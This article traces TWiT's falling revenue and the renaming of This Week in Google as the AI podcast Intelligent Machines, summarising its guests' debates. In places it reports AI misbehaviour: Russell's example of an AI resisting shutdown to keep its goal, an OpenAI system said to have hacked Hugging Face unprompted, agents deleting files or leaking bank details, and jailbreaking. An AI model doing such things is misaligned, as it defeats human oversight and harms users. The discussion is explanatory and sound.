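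TWiT started Club TWiT to earn money from listeners as well as advertisers. For $7 a month, members got ad-free versions of every show, a feed of bonus material and access to a private chat server. TWiT (2021) presented this as a return to its roots in serving enthusiasts, and promised that the free versions would stay as they were. Keeping them preserved the audience that advertisers paid for, but it also meant that listeners could hear the shows without joining. In September 2021 the company began selling ad-free versions of single shows through Apple for $2.99 a month, after listeners said they wanted only one or two.

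The club grew slowly. In June 2023, Lisa Laporte, the company's chief executive and Leo Laporte's wife, told Hot Pod for *Why TWiT cancelled two beloved tech podcasts* that advertising brought in 90% of gross revenue and the club 10%. She had just cancelled Hands-On Photography and All About Android, which had run for 13 years. Her explanation differed somewhat from her husband's. She said the advertising market was weak, but the Android show had also lost much of its audience over two years because Android was no longer as interesting as it had been. She added that all the shows were weaker that year, after strong growth the year before.

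She also hired a new firm, AdvertiseCast, to handle dynamic advertisements, which software inserts into an episode when someone downloads it. AdvertiseCast filled more of the available slots than the previous firm and could find sponsors for the commercials that hosts read themselves.

It was not enough, and in late 2023 the Laportes laid off an editor and two hosts, Jason Howell and Ant Pruitt, to avoid running at a loss. The staff and the number of shows had already fallen to about half their peak.

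In December the company published its targets (TWiT, 2023), which is unusual for a private business. It had originally hoped that 10% of its fans would join the club, but after nearly three years only 1.2% had, or 8,872 members. It was also selling only 60% of its advertising slots. It wanted to sell 85% of them throughout 2024 and to reach 37,500 members by the end of the year. It had missed every growth goal in 2023 and warned of further cuts if it kept missing them.

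If all 8,872 members paid $7 a month, the club brought in about $745,000 a year. If that was still 10% of revenue, as in June, the company's total revenue was around $7.5 million, well below Laporte's figure for 2016. This estimate is rough because some members had discounts, and the membership count and the 10% share are from six months apart.

By July 2024 the company was meeting its advertising goals but not its membership targets, and it decided to give up the studio. Leo and Lisa Laporte told members they were doing this to cut overheads. Ask The Tech Guys ended as a separate programme on July 28, and the Eastside Studio closed on August 9. According to TWiT's *Tickets* page, the last live show there was an episode of This Week in Google. Laporte moved his equipment into an attic, and the remaining employees now work from home on both coasts.

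On June 1, 2025, TWiT raised the price of the club from $7 to $10 a month, citing rising costs, tariffs and changes in digital media. Existing members could stay at $7, so the increase would bring in money only as new people joined, though it also gave undecided listeners a reason to join before June. Single-show subscriptions rose to $5. Later that year, the company announced a partnership with two podcast businesses, Airwave and True Native Media, to enlarge its audience.

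The latest readily available membership count is 8,872, from December 2023, and the latest annual revenue total is from 2016. In 2026 TWiT's home page, *Tech Podcasts From People You Trust*, listed 14 regular shows, about half as many as in 2014. Laporte hosted or co-hosted five of them, including both podcasts he started in 2005.

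## How AI became a main subject of Laporte's shows

Intelligent Machines, a weekly podcast about AI, is one of the five shows Laporte still presents. It was called This Week in Google for its first fifteen years, but it had begun covering more than Google some time before TWiT renamed it.

### This Week in Google, 2009–2025

TWiT launched This Week in Google in August 2009. The network already had weekly shows about Apple's and Microsoft's products, but no show about Google or cloud computing. Laporte's first co-hosts were Gina Trapani, who had founded the tips website Lifehacker, and Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who had just published *What Would Google Do?* Trapani left in 2015. According to TWiT's home page for the show, titled *Intelligent Machines*, Stacey Higginbotham was the third host from May 2016 to August 2023. Paris Martineau, then a reporter at the technology news site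 The Information, joined in October 2023.

TWiT's listing *This Week in Google (Audio)*, from Martineau's time, begins "It's not just Google" and offers conversations about "AI, Internet memes, the future of media" and whatever technology is newest. Google also kept closing products that the panel had followed, such as the social network Google+. TWiT had cancelled its Android podcast in 2023, so it knew the risk of tying a show to one company's products.

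### The new name

Laporte explained the change on New Year's Eve 2025, when he introduced a compilation of the year's interviews (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025)). Early that year, he said, he realized that Google was still interesting mainly for its AI work, and that many other companies were doing interesting things too. He suggested to Jarvis and Martineau that they refocus on AI and rename the show, and "they were all in". They also decided to open each episode by interviewing someone doing or writing something interesting about AI. The name came from *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, a 1990 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Laporte called the show's spiritual father "in some ways".

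TWiT's announcement, *Introducing Intelligent Machines*, was vaguer. It cited the growth of the internet and said AI was everywhere, and it defined an intelligent machine as technology that "adapts, learns, and evolves". Its examples were voice assistants such as Siri, industrial robots and self-driving cars. It did not mention chatbots, which were the reason most people were talking about AI by then.

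The network badly needed advertisers, but neither account mentions money. Five weeks into the new format, Laporte told his co-hosts they would be happy to know that the show had several advertisements that week, as though this were unusual. An episode in November 2026 had four sponsors.

TWiT kept the old numbering and feed, as it did with Ask The Tech Guys. Laporte introduced the February 5, 2025 show as both episode 1 and episode 805. At the end of the year he thanked listeners for staying, "as most of you did", but gave no figures.

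### What fills an episode

In that first episode, Laporte said the show would start with an expert and move on to AI news, after which "everything will descend into chaos" and the programme would turn back into the old one (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 805 transcript* (2025)). The March 12, 2025 episode largely fit this description. Kurzweil predicted that people would one day turn ordinary matter into computers. Soon after he left, Martineau brought up a story about New York corner shops making sandwiches with liquid eggs, and the panel spent several minutes on the egg industry. The following week's episode ran for just under four hours.

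The guests have included people who sell AI and people who want to restrain it. The first was Zack Kass, who had been in charge of bringing OpenAI's products to market. Another was Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until Elon Musk fired the whole team. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 862 transcript*, Laporte introduced her by citing her view that people need to take back agency over AI.

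TWiT publishes a list of the stories in each episode. TWiT's *Flippin' the Bird* (2025) lists 27 stories, besides the interview, for the March 19, 2025, episode. At least 17 are about AI, counting a speech by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a ride in a robotaxi, and seven are about Google or its parent company, Alphabet. TWiT's *I Like Money Bro* (2026) lists 17 stories for the November 18, 2026, episode. Thirteen are about AI, counting a petition by Nvidia employees to bring back their chief executive, and one is about Google.

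AI's share of the stories rose from a little under two-thirds to about three-quarters, while Google's fell from a quarter to almost nothing. Two episodes are too few to measure the change, and one busy week at Google would have altered the second count. Both episodes also date from after the renaming. Still, they suggest that the show was mostly about AI within weeks of its new name, and that coverage of Google took longer to fade.

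### TWiT's own use of AI

Software transcribes these shows, and TWiT warns that the transcripts may not be word for word. For example, Kurzweil talked about "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds a year to life expectancy every year, but TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript* (2025) has "longevity escape philosophy". The software also attributes some remarks to the wrong speaker, which is a worse problem for anyone who wants to know what Laporte thinks.

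TWiT also turns interviews into short articles labeled "AI-created, human-edited". One appeared under the byline of TWiT producer Benito Gonzalez two days after the March 19, 2025 show. The company had cut its staff by about half, and this was presumably a cheap way to get a readable article out of a very long recording.

Members of Club TWiT can also join a monthly AI user group, which Laporte hosts. At its sixteenth meeting, he described the format to newcomers as "No agenda, we just get together and talk", according to TWiT.

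### What AI can do

Laporte began Intelligent Machines by saying that AI was probably the most important thing to happen in technology since the internet or the personal computer, and perhaps since the Industrial Revolution or the printing press. He added that even people who work on AI are sometimes puzzled by how it works. When Kass asked whether he understood what was happening, Laporte said it felt "fairly unpredictable". He agreed that technology tends towards good things in the long run, with "a few bumps in the road".

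Jarvis was more skeptical and asked Kass to define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, because hardly anybody who uses the term does so. It usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Kass called it a marketing term, then defined it as "human intellectual equivalence" and said "we're probably there". Jarvis sided with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought AI would be lucky to match a cat in the near term. Mike Elgan, standing in for Martineau, objected to the idea of a threshold. He argued that AI was already far better than people at some things and far worse at others, so an average couldn't show whether AGI had arrived.

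Five weeks later, Kurzweil defined AGI much more strictly, as AI that can match the experts in every field at once. He expected it by 2029, as he had since 1999. He recalled that several hundred experts at a Stanford conference had thought a century more likely. Laporte replied, "I think you're closer than 100, for sure."

The interview was friendly, sometimes too friendly. Laporte cited an 86% accuracy rate for Kurzweil's predictions but did not ask how Kurzweil, who had done the scoring himself, had arrived at it. Nobody corrected Kurzweil when he wrongly said that Waymo's self-driving cars had had no accidents. Laporte did notice a dip at the end of a chart Kurzweil was using to show rising incomes. After the interview, he praised the book as "very optimistic", but said that one of Kurzweil's correct predictions, a pocket device with a permanent internet connection, had not been so difficult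 to make in 1999.

Martineau asked what would stop companies from replacing their workers, and large parts of the economy from collapsing, if AI will soon do practically everything better than people. Kurzweil answered that people will merge with AI and become much smarter. But he put AGI in 2029 and the merger in the 2030s, which leaves some years when companies could use AI instead of workers. Later in the interview, he said everybody would need some kind of stipend.

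By the summer of 2026, the argument had moved on to whether AI understands anything. Henry Blodget, the founder of Business Insider, was the guest on July 29 in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 881 transcript* (2026). He had given a novel of his to Anthropic's AI, Claude, which read it in 14 seconds and disagreed with him about the moral choice the hero faces. Blodget could not see how anyone would call that a mere jumble of words. Laporte asked how he got an honest opinion out of something so "sycophantic", and Blodget advised asking for one. That may not be enough, since a system that tries to please people can also criticize their work just because they want criticism.

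Laporte said nobody knows what consciousness is, so he could not tell whether an AI has it and could only look at its outputs. He said he could likewise tell only that Blodget seemed conscious. The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out that Blodget has the same kind of brain as Laporte, which is a reason to think him conscious regardless of what he says. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whom Blodget had interviewed, thinks today's language models will never be conscious.

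Martineau was more sceptical of the models' writing than of the idea that they might have minds. She said even the leading models' prose was "missing a little something", especially over the length of a book, though she admitted she was biased as a writer.

### Extinction and other dangers

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had sorted opinions on AI into four camps, and Jarvis described them on the first show. Doomers think AI will destroy everybody, and gloomers worry about issues such as its environmental impact. Bloomers expect great benefits with some controls, and zoomers want to go as fast as possible. Laporte said, "Sometimes I'm a doomer, sometimes I'm a psychotic zoomer."

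Laporte was already less relaxed than he had been the day before. Steve Gibson had devoted that week's Security Now to jailbreaking, which means tricking an AI into doing what its makers have tried to prevent. By his own account, Laporte's first response was "so what?" Gibson gave the example of someone using an AI to create an unknown toxin with no cure, and Laporte now put the same example to Kass. Kass replied that somebody would find an antidote for every toxin. Elgan said this would happen only if somebody had an incentive to look, and pointed out that social media companies have little reason to cure people of social media. Kass did not address how long finding an antidote might take, though one that arrived a year after the toxin would offer little protection.

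The transcript attributes to Kass the claim that AI safety is an illusion. The claim fits badly with the rest of his answer and follows more naturally from what Laporte and Jarvis had just been saying, but the transcript does not show which of them said it.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Jarvis called it an "egotistical effort by certain AI boys" to advertise how powerful they are. Some of them may well enjoy feeling powerful, but that is weak evidence of whether their estimates are right.

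On March 19, 2025, the show presented the opposing view in a long interview with Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on the risks of AI. He had written an essay against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. According to TWiT's AI-generated article about the interview, he put the chance of AI that is intelligent, general and able to act on its own at "nearly 100%" if research continued on its course. When Martineau asked why he was so confident that technology companies could build it, he pointed to the enormous investment and to AI's steady improvement on every measure. The improvement is stronger evidence, because the investment shows only that companies are trying.

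Laporte asked why such a machine would be a threat. Aguirre answered that nobody fully understands how these systems work, so nobody can predict what they will do. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without malice or fear of death, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Almost any goal gives a machine similar reasons to protect itself and to acquire resources and power, and more capable machines are harder to control. Aguirre said people could keep such AI under strict control, make sure it shared human values, or decline to build it, but they only know how to do the last.

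Laporte compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. Aguirre said the difference was that nobody today is in a race with the Nazis and "we could easily not build these things". At the end Laporte said that nobody had used the bomb, presumably meaning since the United States dropped two in 1945, because people knew it would be the end of life, "and that realization saved us". The parallel is less comforting than he made it sound, since governments held back partly because they knew exactly what a bomb would do, and Aguirre's complaint is that nobody knows what superintelligence would do.

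The same episode's story list includes a New York Times column about AGI under the heading "Kevin Roose joins the AGI cult", so the programme had not adopted Aguirre's position.

In 2026 the AI news became more alarming. On April 8 Laporte opened the show by saying of Anthropic's new model, Mythos, "They say it's too dangerous to be released. Is it?" (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 865 transcript* (2026)). On July 22 the show covered a report by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that an unannounced OpenAI system had broken into it without a person directing the attack. "It's starting to get weird," Laporte said in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 880 transcript* (2026). These lines sound much more concerned than the earlier "so what?", but they are weak evidence that he changed his mind, because he says them at the top of a show to keep people listening.

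He kept returning to the subject that autumn. On October 7, in TWiT's *Previously on Swarm Chasers* (2026), the panel discussed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, and their tendency to delete important files or post someone's bank details in the office chat. The story list for November 18 included an OpenAI board member's worry that an AI takeover of society could be months away. These published lists are evidence of what Laporte thought worth discussing, but not of his opinions. Other people hosted some of that autumn's gloomier episodes. Devindra Hardawar hosted TWiT's *Bad AI Vibes* (2026), an episode of This Week in Tech, and Louis Maresca hosted the October 21 episode of Intelligent Machines, TWiT's *It All Comes Back to Cats* (2026).

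### Who should control AI

Laporte is much more definite about ownership. He told Kurzweil, who works at Google, that he did not want Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or China to control AI, and that it should benefit all humankind. He was "very happy" that AI had not become a proprietary technology, meaning that the basic methods behind language models are public knowledge, so many companies can build them. This is a weaker kind of openness than publishing a finished model for anyone to download, because a company can use public methods and still keep its model private, as OpenAI and Google mostly do.

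Kurzweil agreed about competition but advised people to use a large company's model, because a large company has a reputation to protect and can be held liable. Laporte said, "Good point," and remarked that DeepSeek, a Chinese firm that two months earlier had released a strong model for anyone to download, was not such a company. Laporte had accepted an argument against the kind of small competitor that keeps a few companies from controlling AI, but neither man discussed this conflict.

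Laporte has mostly asked questions about regulation. When Kass told him that innovation solves problems and policy seldom does, Laporte asked whether Kass was putting his faith in AI or in the free market. He asked Kurzweil whether governments should help make AI safe. Kurzweil said he did not really have an answer and that large companies already had ethical guidelines. Laporte then asked whether OpenAI was a good steward, and Kurzweil said he thought so. Laporte did not say what he thought governments should do.

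His one clear reversal concerned the Bee, a wrist device that records its owner's conversations and sends them to an AI for analysis. In February 2025 he was wearing one and had its makers on as guests (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 807 transcript* (2025)). He told Kurzweil in March that the analysis was still "somewhat trivial", but that he was building up a store of information that would be really valuable once AI improved. That July he opened a show by promising an apology for having recommended the device, because its makers had sold it to Amazon (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 829 transcript*). He had turned against the Owlcam dashboard camera in a similar way when its ownership changed. The Bee was a more serious case because the value he saw in it depended on one company keeping years of his private conversations, and he had no say in who bought that company.

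An AI model that runs on its owner's computer avoids this problem because the recordings don't have to go to any company. On November 11, 2026, Laporte promoted TWiT's *Culling the Herd* (2026) mainly as a discussion of such models. The guest was Ash Hart, the developer of TensorFold, which TWiT said could make AI run two or even four times as fast on a listener's own hardware.
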